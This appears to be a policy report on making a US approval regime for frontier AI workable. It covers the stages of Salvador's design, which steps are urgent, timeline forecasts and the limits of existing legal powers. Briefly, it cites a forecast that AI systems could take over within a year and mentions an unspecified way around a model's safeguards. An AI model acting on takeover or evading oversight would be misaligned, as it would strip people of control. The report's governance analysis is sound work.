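# Making an approval regime for frontier AI workable soon: what has to be done, and what has to be done first

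## What is an approval regime for frontier AI, and what does it need in order to work?

An approval regime for frontier AI would forbid companies to release their most capable models, and perhaps to train them or use them in-house, until a government regulator had examined test evidence and found the models safe enough. The US already approves new medicines and new types of airliner this way. Proposals to treat AI similarly came before Congress in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for licensing in the Senate and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included it. US policy has since moved away from licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution points out, said that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. *Certified Safe* (Salvador,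 2024) provides a detailed design for an approval regime, specifying the stages, the documents and an imaginary agency to run them.

In this report, a model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Most of this training is pretraining, in which the model acquires broad knowledge from a large share of the useful text on the internet. Fine-tuning then narrows that knowledge to a particular use, such as answering questions helpfully. The finished weights are a single computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. Deployment means putting the model to use, either publicly, where outsiders can use it, or internally, where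 only the developer does.

### What sets approval apart

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as a release, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator.) The testing requirement and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. A firm runs its trials the way the regulator wants because it cannot sell without them, and it tests more than it would by choice because the regulator's standard for release is probably higher than its own. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's trust. Salvador expects this to matter a lot in AI, where rivals overtake a leading model so quickly that every company soon needs its next approval.

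Other kinds of regulation, such as disclosure and registration, don't include a veto. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes disclosure, which requires a company to tell the public something about its system, from registration, which requires it to tell the government. Registration is little more than a formality, but it lets the state know who is doing what and respond if something goes wrong. Licensing makes an activity illegal until an official has reviewed the case and given permission. Approval regulation is a form of licensing that applies to a product and relies on experimental evidence, whereas a lawyer's license applies to a person.

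An audit is an outside check on a company or its system. Its findings can inform an approval decision, but a law can also require audits and leave the release decision to the company. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it happens. Salvador doubts that liability alone could contain the gravest risks, because victims would struggle to prove negligence in a technology that few people understand, and because damages for a catastrophe could bankrupt the company. He would keep liability alongside approval. Registration can also accompany approval. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats a register of frontier models as part of the legal groundwork for making any rules.

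The labels can mislead. Guha and colleagues note that the US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits in detail, which amounts to approval. Salvador goes further and counts any regulator that can order recalls as effectively an approval regulator. That stretches the term, since a recall comes after the product has reached the public and doesn't have to be based on a test.

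Lawmakers also have to choose when the veto applies. In most high-risk industries it applies at deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that this may be inadequate for AI. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a company may never release it widely, instead using it to develop intellectual property that it sells in other forms. Salvador therefore wants approval before training as well as before deployment, though he allows that a first version might start with deployment only.

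### Drugs and aircraft

A mass poisoning led Congress to give the FDA the power to block new drugs before sale. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. At the time, federal law let the government act only against drugs already on sale. In 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug works.

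A company with a promising compound now starts by studying its dose and toxicity, and needs the FDA's permission before giving it to people. Clinical trials follow in phases, which together can last a decade. The earliest test for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and later ones test safety and effect in patients. The company then submits its results, and a review team has six to ten months to decide. After approval, the FDA can still demand further trials or take the drug off the market, but companies do not always comply with its demands for studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

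When a manufacturer proposes a new type of aircraft, it works with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on a certification basis, which lists the requirements that the aircraft must meet. Most of these come from the federal code, and they are exact. For example, a twin-engined airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the take-off surface. The FAA adds special conditions for novel features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. The manufacturer shows by ground and flight tests that the aircraft meets each requirement, and FAA pilots fly some of the tests themselves.

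Salvador uses aviation as his main template and points to its safety record, with two deaths in US commercial aviation from 2010 to 2022. He also reports a major failure, in which Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing later paid more than $2.5 billion over the fraud. When a regulator bases its decisions on a company's own data, the quality of those decisions depends on how well it can check the data.

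### One model through the process

The regulator in Salvador's design is a "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy. A developer has to apply if it plans to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model. Salvador took this threshold from a 2023 executive order, and no known model had crossed it when he wrote. The process has five phases. Each of the first four ends with a gate, which the developer may not pass without the regulator's approval.

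| Phase | Main work | What the gate turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Planning the model and its size | Compute Report |
| Before training | Forecasting abilities, securing the sites | Training Authorization |
| Training | Monitoring the run, agreeing conditions and tests | Certification Basis and Project-Specific Certification Plan |
| Showing and finding compliance | Running the tests, checking the results | Model Deployment Card and Instructions for Continued Safety |
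| After deployment | Retesting, incident reports, inspections | No further gate |

A hypothetical company is planning a model called Heron. While its engineers are still choosing among ideas, they talk informally with the regulator about which features they could later show to be safe. Then they file the Compute Report, which states how much computation they plan to use. Heron's figure is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is large enough to keep it in the process. A smaller project would normally drop out here, unless the regulator noticed something unusual in its design.

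The company next applies for permission to train. It describes Heron's architecture and training data, the schedule, and the intended deployment. It must also forecast Heron's performance at a series of checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), with a margin of error for each. These forecasts determine how strict the safety measures and data center security must be, so the company will have to take needless precautions if it guesses too high and risks a halt if it guesses too low. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application, and if the board is satisfied, the regulator grants the Training Authorization.

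Training takes months, and planning for the tests happens alongside it. Suppose that a third of the way through, Heron already equals the best existing models and is still improving fast. The company has to revise its forecasts and tighten security, and the board may stop the run. The regulator leads the drafting of the Certification Basis, the list of conditions for this one model, and the company drafts a plan of experiments to show that Heron meets each condition. Because the checkpoints suggest that Heron will be able to navigate the internet unaided, the regulator adds a special condition that Heron must reliably obey the files that list what automated visitors to a website should leave alone.

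Once the documents are agreed and the regulator has the final model, the company runs the experiments, using methods meant to draw out Heron's worst behavior. It then uses the results to argue that Heron meets each condition. The regulator has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which, and may add its own. Suppose Heron fails a condition for public release. The company could fine-tune the model and repeat a large share of the tests, but it instead asks for a narrower deployment to which the condition does not apply. The regulator agrees and issues a Model Deployment Card, which states the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal.

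From then on, Heron is subject to the Instructions for Continued Safety. The company and the regulator retest it from time to time, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of existing models. The company reports accidents and near misses. If inspectors find a breach, the regulator can fine the company or revoke the certification.

All of this is still only a proposal, and it lacks its most important part, the list of conditions for the Certification Basis. Salvador says a sufficient list would probably be longer than his whole report.

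### How well AI fits the pattern

There are still good reasons to try the method on AI. Developers build frontier models in much the same order, from design through an expensive training run to testing and release, so the gates can follow steps they already take. Few companies can afford to build these models, so a regulator can examine each applicant closely. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, rising towards $1 billion by 2027. The companies also know much more than the state about what their models can do. Approval gives them a reason to share that knowledge, since they cannot release a model until they have made their case to the regulator.

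Carpenter and Ezell ask what has made approval workable for drugs. The FDA can identify the product and its maker, and it knows when someone is running a trial. It also has a fair idea of what might go wrong. For instance, researchers have long studied liver damage from medicines, and trials can include enough patients to estimate the risk.

AI is a much less stable product to regulate. A molecule stays the same, but a developer or a customer can fine-tune a model or build software around it that extends what it can do, and either step may change the danger. It is not obvious when the result becomes a new product that needs a new approval. This also makes harm harder to assess, because a regulator can pool evidence of harm only across products that are sufficiently alike.

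Estimating the odds of harm is a worse problem. The economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, even the list may be incomplete. Testers tend to look for dangers that someone has already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

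Harm from AI may also spread in ways that a national agency cannot contain. A drug that fails in trials is unlikely to hurt anyone once it is shelved. But a thief can copy an unreleased AI model and run it elsewhere, and a laboratory in a country with laxer laws can build a model similar to one the US regulator has refused.

Aviation is a better precedent than medicine on one of these points, because type certification does not depend on trials with thousands of patients, so the lack of large samples matters less. But it does depend on engineers knowing which properties keep an aircraft in the air, which they learned over decades of flights and crashes. Nobody can yet state the equivalent of the 1.2 percent climb gradient for a model's behavior. Salvador more or less grants this, since he classes both writing a complete list of conditions and showing that a model meets them as "deep" challenges,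 meaning that approval cannot succeed without significant further work on them.

The advocate and the skeptics disagree less than they seem to. They agree that a small number of rich developers would make oversight easier, that the scale of computing in frontier training runs could help a regulator detect unreported ones, and that the science of testing is immature. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible for AI. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules might supply the missing conditions, as happened with drugs over most of a century. But they also see a risk in waiting, because the most severe harms might create a situation "from which it is hard to escape." That risk is a reason to start the preparatory work before deciding whether to adopt the regime.

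### What the regime presupposes

Heron's review depended on several conditions. The regulator had the legal power to refuse approval, so its decision was more than advice. Someone had written the conditions for approval, and tests existed that could show whether Heron met them. A rule required Heron, but not minor models, to go through the process. The regulator also had some way to find out if the company trained Heron in secret or quietly put it to work for its own engineers. It employed people who could judge the evidence and keep the model file from being stolen. Finally, the review finished while Heron was still worth releasing.

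*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that establishing an agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release would take months, if not years. Salvador would begin with tests, conditions and tracking computing power, with work on filtering, delay, whistleblowers and security to follow by the time the regime starts. Salvador does not include a statute to create the veto in either stage.

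## Which steps are urgent, and on what grounds?

*Certified Safe* recommends seven steps, which fall into two groups. Salvador doesn't rank the steps within either group, so the numbers below just follow his order.

Urgent:

1. Improve evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold.
2. Specify deployment readiness conditions, the list of things that a company must show about a model before deploying it.
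3. Track computing power, so that the government can find large training runs.

By the first approvals:

4. Cut regulatory overhead, the time and money that approval adds to developing and releasing a model.
5. Protect and reward whistleblowers at AI companies.
6. Look for a better rule than training compute alone for deciding which models must go through approval.
7. Secure the regulator's own information, so that companies can safely hand over their secrets.

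He puts evaluations, conditions and compute tracking first because they need a great deal of work before approval could be effective at all. Anyone who wants a regime in the next few years should therefore start on them as soon as practicable. The remaining steps are just as necessary, but the regulator can introduce them with its first projects and improve them as it goes. He doesn't estimate how long any of the seven steps would take.

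### Hard problems and urgent ones

Salvador also grades the obstacles to approval, but the grades don't match the split between urgent steps and the rest, so the urgent steps aren't simply the ones that deal with the hardest problems. Besides the deep obstacles, there are shallow ones, which are fairly certain not to get in the way, and blurry ones, which could turn out either way. The table's pairing of obstacles with steps is approximate, since some steps help with several obstacles.

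| Obstacle | Grade | Closest step | His timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | Shallow | Compute tracking | Urgent |
| Faked experiments or results | Blurry | Evaluations | Urgent |
| Neglect of required safety and security measures | Blurry | Whistleblower protection | Later |
| Hidden deployment | Deep | Whistleblower protection | Later |
| Estimating the scale and odds of harm | Blurry | Evaluations | Urgent |
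| Writing a complete list of conditions | Deep | Readiness conditions | Urgent |
| Showing that a model meets them | Deep | Evaluations | Urgent |
| Hiring experts | Blurry | None | None |
| Too many companies to oversee | Shallow | None | None |
| Decay of the compute threshold | Deep | Better rule for which models apply | Later |
| Burdens on small or new companies | Shallow | None | None |
| Effect of overhead on the US lead in AI | Deep | Less overhead | Later |
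| Other theories of regulation may work better | Not graded | None | None |

Hidden training is an easy problem, but work on the remedy is urgent because part of it will be slow. Salvador thinks a company would struggle to hide a frontier training run, because few data centers are large enough and the cost deters most people from trying. He also wants the government to work with chip designers on hardware that can report how customers are using it. Engineers would have to design and test that hardware, and manufacturers would have to get it into data centers, before a regulator could learn anything from it.

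Remedies for three deep obstacles are left for later: hidden deployment, where a company uses a model without approval, perhaps only in-house; the decay of the compute threshold, as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computation; and the overhead of the approval process. Each delay has a plausible reason that has little to do with how hard the problem is. A whistleblower law to address hidden deployment needs votes in Congress but no new science. A compute threshold can serve as a stopgap while researchers look for something better. Overhead is hard to measure before there is a process to observe, and Salvador expects it to fall as the regulator and the companies accumulate tests and experience.

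The case for leaving overhead until later is the weakest of these. Decisions about how many conditions a model must meet, and how much testing to repeat after a change, also determine how long approval will take. Most of those decisions will be hard to undo by the time of the first approvals, so some of the work on overhead should happen while the conditions are being drafted.

Another reason to treat compute tracking as urgent is that other defenses depend on it. Salvador points out that a company has to train a secret model before it can deploy one, so a regulator that can detect training also has some protection against hidden deployment. This doesn't help in a case he also describes, where a company waits until a supervised training run ends, then secretly copies the model and gives it to its own engineers. In that case, the regulator depends on someone inside the company to report it.

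### Working back from the deadline

It makes more sense to judge a step's urgency by its lead time (how long it takes from its start until the regime can rely on it) and its dependence (which other steps have to wait for it). An example with invented durations shows how the two combine.

Suppose that in 24 months companies will need approval to release a frontier model. Drafting the conditions for approval takes 12 months. Engineers can't write the tests until they know the conditions, and the tests take another 9 months. The regulator then spends 3 months on a trial run with a real model. That adds up to 24 months, so the drafting has to start today. Every month of delay means that the approval requirement takes effect either later or with unfinished tests.

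Now suppose that a whistleblower law takes 8 months and doesn't have to wait for anything else. Congress could leave it for 16 months and still have it ready on the day. Project planners call this spare time slack:

slack = months until the deadline − length of the step − length of everything that must follow it

That is 24 − 12 − (9 + 3) = 0 for the conditions and 24 − 8 − 0 = 16 for the whistleblower law.

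Difficulty matters here because it makes durations hard to predict. Nobody has ever written a full set of conditions for a frontier model, and if the drafting takes 18 months instead of 12, the gate will be delayed by half a year. The whistleblower law, by contrast, could take twice as long as planned and still arrive on time. So a difficult obstacle is most urgent when other work depends on it.

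The example also casts some doubt on the order of Salvador's first two items. General research on evaluations can start at any time, but tests that support an approval decision must match specific conditions. Salvador worries that the present patchwork of tests may be hard to map onto the conditions, and that this may limit which conditions a regulator can set. If so, the people writing conditions and the people building tests should work together from the start. This would also save time, because testers could start on the early conditions while others were still in draft.

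Like legal authority, staffing isn't among the seven steps. Salvador does discuss hiring, and grades it blurry. He argues that although governments struggle to recruit AI experts, his regulator would handle few projects at once and could borrow academics as consultants. He may be right about how many people the regulator needs, but that doesn't settle when it needs them. Suppose it needs trained examiners for the trial run in month 21, and hiring and training them takes 15 months. Then it has to start by month 6, ten months before work on the whistleblower law has to begin. A few experts are needed even earlier, to draft the conditions. A statute is harder to schedule because its timing depends on votes.

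### Two other orders

*Frontier AI Regulation* divides the work into three building blocks. The first is a standing, government-backed process for writing safety standards and revising them as the technology changes. The second is visibility into what developers are doing, which regulators get through disclosure, reports, audits and whistleblowers. The third is compliance, for which Anderljung and colleagues describe increasingly strict options: voluntary self-certification, penalties imposed by a supervisor for breaches, or a legal requirement to get a license in advance.

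They thought in 2023 that governments could encourage standards and consider increasing visibility "today," partly because both would also help with harms from existing systems. They thought licensing should wait for evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that milder tools were inadequate, because they feared that acting sooner would lock in rules for a technology that people barely understood. This makes visibility urgent for a reason missing from the scheduling example, since without reports and tests a government can't tell whether those conditions for licensing have been met.

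*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), goes further in separating preparation from control. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. According to LawAI's announcement, the argument rests on the assumptions that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that it will need some government oversight because it would have both military and civilian uses. It also assumes that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

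They therefore put reporting and transparency rules first, because agencies make better decisions with better information and need practice in handling it securely. Audits come next, to check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. They also want Congress to give a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. But they call recruiting and keeping top talent the most important factor, and want governments to hire more of it than their current duties require. Bullock (2026), writing about the essay in July, puts whistleblower protection first, alongside reporting and transparency.

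| Step | *Certified Safe* | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Winter and Bullock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Urgent | Now | Now |
| Safety standards or conditions | Urgent | Now | Binding rules only when a need is clear |
| Reports to government | Urgent, for computing power | Now | First |
| Whistleblower protection | By the first approvals | Now | Among the first |
| Expert staff | Not listed | Now | Now, and most important |
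| Power to refuse approval | Not listed | Only if severe risk appears and milder tools fall short | Not now |

All three want better evaluations soon. They differ most over whistleblowers and staff because they start from different assumptions. Salvador works back from an approval regime to what it will need on its first day. Winter and Bullock don't assume there will be one, so they favor steps that are useful whatever governments decide. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, similarly favors policies that do good across as many timelines as possible.

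Judged that way, several of Salvador's steps change rank. Whistleblower protection moves up, since it would bring warnings to the government under almost any policy. Evaluations stay near the top, because companies need them with or without a regulator. Compute tracking also ranks fairly high because, as Salvador notes, it would help enforce export controls on chips. Research on approval overhead drops to the bottom, because it's of little use if nobody has to seek approval. A full set of readiness conditions ranks in the middle, because a company could use it voluntarily, but much of its value depends on having an approval requirement to attach it to.

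The steps that would be useful in any case have a strong practical claim to come first, because they need less political agreement and most of them impose little burden. Winter and Bullock estimate that the proposed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They add that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The rule lapsed after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it. Salvador had relied on the same order, which required large data centers to report their location and capacity, when he graded hidden training as shallow. With the order revoked, that grade seems slightly too optimistic.

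This approach can put off the slowest work. In the example, a government that began with an 8-month whistleblower law and only then turned to the conditions would open its gate 8 months late. Winter and Bullock's own premise about long lead times counts against the approach, because a veto that might one day be necessary needs written conditions, and writing them will also take years. Their evidence that governments predict technology badly is a much stronger reason not to impose rules early than not to draft them.

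### The risk of building the wrong thing

Preparation could still lock in a bad regime. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to change once a government has committed to it, and they give examples of rules that aged badly. In 1992 Congress passed a home audio recording law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Had SB 1047 become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold.

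Draft readiness conditions could also become hard to change. If a committee writes them around current models and companies build their testing around the drafts, both will soon have a reason to keep them. Salvador mentions that models outgrow nearly every benchmark within a few years, so a condition tied to a particular score could become meaningless before the approval regime takes effect.

A related worry is that governments with the tools to intervene may do so too soon or for bad reasons. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of this risk. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government was abusing powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. They argue that the powers they do recommend, which involve reports, tests and hiring, leave little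 room for abuse and that elected officials can oversee them.

That reply is fair for information-gathering but not for a veto, because an official who can withhold approval from a company's next model has far more leverage over the company than one who receives its reports. The lock-in objection is therefore strongest against passing a licensing statute early, and much weaker against the preparatory steps, none of which stops a release.

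Waiting can also cause lock-in. A government with no tests, staff or draft conditions may have to act in a hurry after a disaster, and a regime it puts together in a few weeks could be just as hard to undo. Winter and Bullock make this point to people who want less regulation, since an unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly and badly.

They also suggest some ways to keep rules flexible. An agency can update the definition of a frontier model faster than a legislature can, although leaving this to an agency gives more power to unelected officials. If-then rules take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. Conditions written this way could exist for years before they bound anyone, which would give researchers time to test and correct them. This seems to me the wrong kind of certainty for a statute, but it suits a draft.

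### What forecasts do to the schedule

The 24 months in the example were arbitrary. In practice, the deadline would depend on a judgment about when models will be dangerous enough to need approval, and forecasts of AI progress have changed a lot in 2026.

In April 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This shift of more than a year came only three months after the group published its forecasting model.

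In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly and changed their method. They had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but it was unclear how long those tasks would have to be for an AI to count as an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

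The November update went further. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the group now forecasts that AI will be superhuman at AI research in 2027. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

If the gate has to be ready by then, the deadline is about 13 months away. The chain of conditions, tests and trial run would finish 11 months late, while the whistleblower law would still have 5 months to spare. An earlier deadline reduces every step's slack by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking by slack, but it may change the sensible order of work. If the longest chain can't finish in time, there is more reason to start with the steps that can still meet the deadline.

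Alternatively, the regulator could shorten the process to 13 months by covering only the gravest dangers. It could write conditions for those in 5 months, build tests for them in another 5, and keep the 3-month trial. The resulting approval regime would miss many risks, but it would be in place sooner.

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter *Beyond Imitation*, doubts the November forecast. The forecast relies on a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, about how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but he argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. Getting from automated AI research to expert ability in everything else may be slow, for instance because AI developers have to collect data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence on that step. He also thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely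 cause of the speed-up.

If Tadepalli is right, how much extra time a regulator has depends on what the approval requirement is meant to guard against. If the main danger is an AI that outperforms experts at everything, a slower route to it could add years. But a model that does a company's AI research is already a powerful model in internal deployment, and Tadepalli's point about other fields doesn't mean it will arrive any later. A regime that covers internal use would therefore need to be ready sooner than one that covers only public release.

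The recent record gives some reason to lean toward the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But 18 months is too short a record to settle whether progress will run into the obstacles that Tadepalli describes.

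Serious opinion on timing still varies very widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, whereas the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. On Christiano's timeline, even the shortened chain would not reliably finish in time, which helps explain why he calls for a pause rather than an approval process. Patel's forecast may leave time for the full chain, with some margin for overruns.

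With estimates this far apart, the consequences of being wrong matter more than the best guess. A government that prepares too early wastes money and has to rewrite some conditions, but one that prepares too late may be unable to make up the time, because a larger budget won't quickly produce experienced examiners. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, given what is at stake. Their argument works for tests and staff, where the main risk of starting early is wasted money. It works less well for detailed conditions if powerful AI is still a decade off, because the conditions would describe models unlike the ones they will be used to judge.

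Passing a new statute is the hardest step to fit into a short schedule. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock. If the forecasts of rapid AI progress are right, any approval regime that is ready in time will probably have to rely on powers the government already has.

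## What legal power to hold back a model exists, and what is missing?

No US statute lets the government refuse to approve an AI model. In June 2026 it still held back two companies' newest models by sending one company an export-control order and the other a request. That month's events are the best evidence available of how far the government can stretch existing law.

### Executive Order 14409

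Some officials wanted more than a voluntary scheme. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, head of President Trump's National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the FDA approves medicines, but the tech industry and others in the White House pushed back. The order Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity.

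Under the order, several departments develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before a limited early release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release.

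The disclaimer in section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. It doesn't limit the powers agencies already have under other laws, which section 5 leaves intact. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company can't sue to hold the government to the disclaimer.

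NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that section 3 of the order rules out licensing but also creates a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which licensing would need. That's right for hacking, but the order doesn't provide for a similar benchmark for biological weapons or for models that escape their developers' control.

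### The export-control letter

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the directive on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the models were back the next day.

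Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce can use such a letter to privately "inform" a company that it needs a license for a particular export, without first issuing a public rule. Commerce has done this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, usually naming the customers it is worried about. It had never before used a letter to put a product off limits to all foreigners.

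The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

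Both grounds relied on a somewhat broad reading of the law. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code, not the model itself. Commerce had also concluded, in three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all of them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The directive lasted only 18 days, so the court may never rule on that point.

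The government didn't publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that, by its account, other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, and without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew more than they shared.

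OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before a planned open launch on June 26, and officials asked it to start with a small group of partners instead. OpenAI agreed, although Stratfor reports that the company did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead on July 8 for a broad launch.

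### Is this already licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is in effect a licensing system, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise." Their case rests on the two episodes together. No law obliged OpenAI to delay its launch, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse a request.

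I think GPT-5.6 is the better evidence for this view, because OpenAI showed the model to officials and launched it broadly only after they agreed, as a company would under an approval regime. The directive to Anthropic was a license requirement, but Commerce imposed it after release, which makes it closer to a recall.

It still falls short of approval as Carpenter and Ezell define it, since no rule made OpenAI run particular tests and nobody has said which results would have led to a refusal. The missing pieces are the ones that separate a regulator's decision from an official's preference:

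- **Criteria.** The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.
- **Deadlines.** OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the go-ahead. The order's 30 days limit how long the government has early access, and nothing in it obliges officials to reach a decision.
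- **Reasons.** Neither company received a public explanation of what was wrong with its model or what would put it right.
- **Appeal.** Export-control law excludes most actions taken under it from ordinary court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger is largely left to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A request, meanwhile, gives a company hardly anything to appeal against.

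These gaps also make abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election, as a trusted partner, while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework nobody outside would know. Just Security notes that some people wondered whether the government had singled out Anthropic with the June letter, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

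These powers are a flawed foundation for an approval regime. They can take a model away from all its users within hours, but they are too legally uncertain for a company or a regulator to plan around. They also apply to a model only through its foreign users, so a company that kept a dangerous model in-house and gave it only to American staff would be much harder to stop this way.

### What a statute would have to grant

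The core of an approval statute is a default ban on release, so a company has to wait until it can show that its model is safe. Under an emergency power, the model stays on sale until the government shows that it is dangerous. The difference matters when the evidence is inconclusive, which could be the case for many models because the science of testing is immature.

The ban has to define release. Lawmakers tend to define deployment as giving outsiders access, so a law meant to cover a company's own use of a model, as Salvador would like, must do so explicitly.

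A single agency then needs the power to write the conditions and make the decision. In June, a developer had to deal with an arrangement involving the NSA, Commerce, the Treasury, Homeland Security and the White House, with no public rule about whose agreement was final.

The agency also needs the right to enter the company's premises and see the evidence, including the weights, the training data and the company's own test results. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, although it allows more leeway in industries with a long history of close regulation. An AI statute could create a quick warrant procedure or make consent to inspection a condition of approval.

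Penalties have to be large enough to matter to companies with billions in revenue. The agency also needs the power to recall a model if dangers come to light after release. A company that is refused approval needs written reasons and a court that can review them. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic asked for roughly this, a power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

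### The bills that come closest

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

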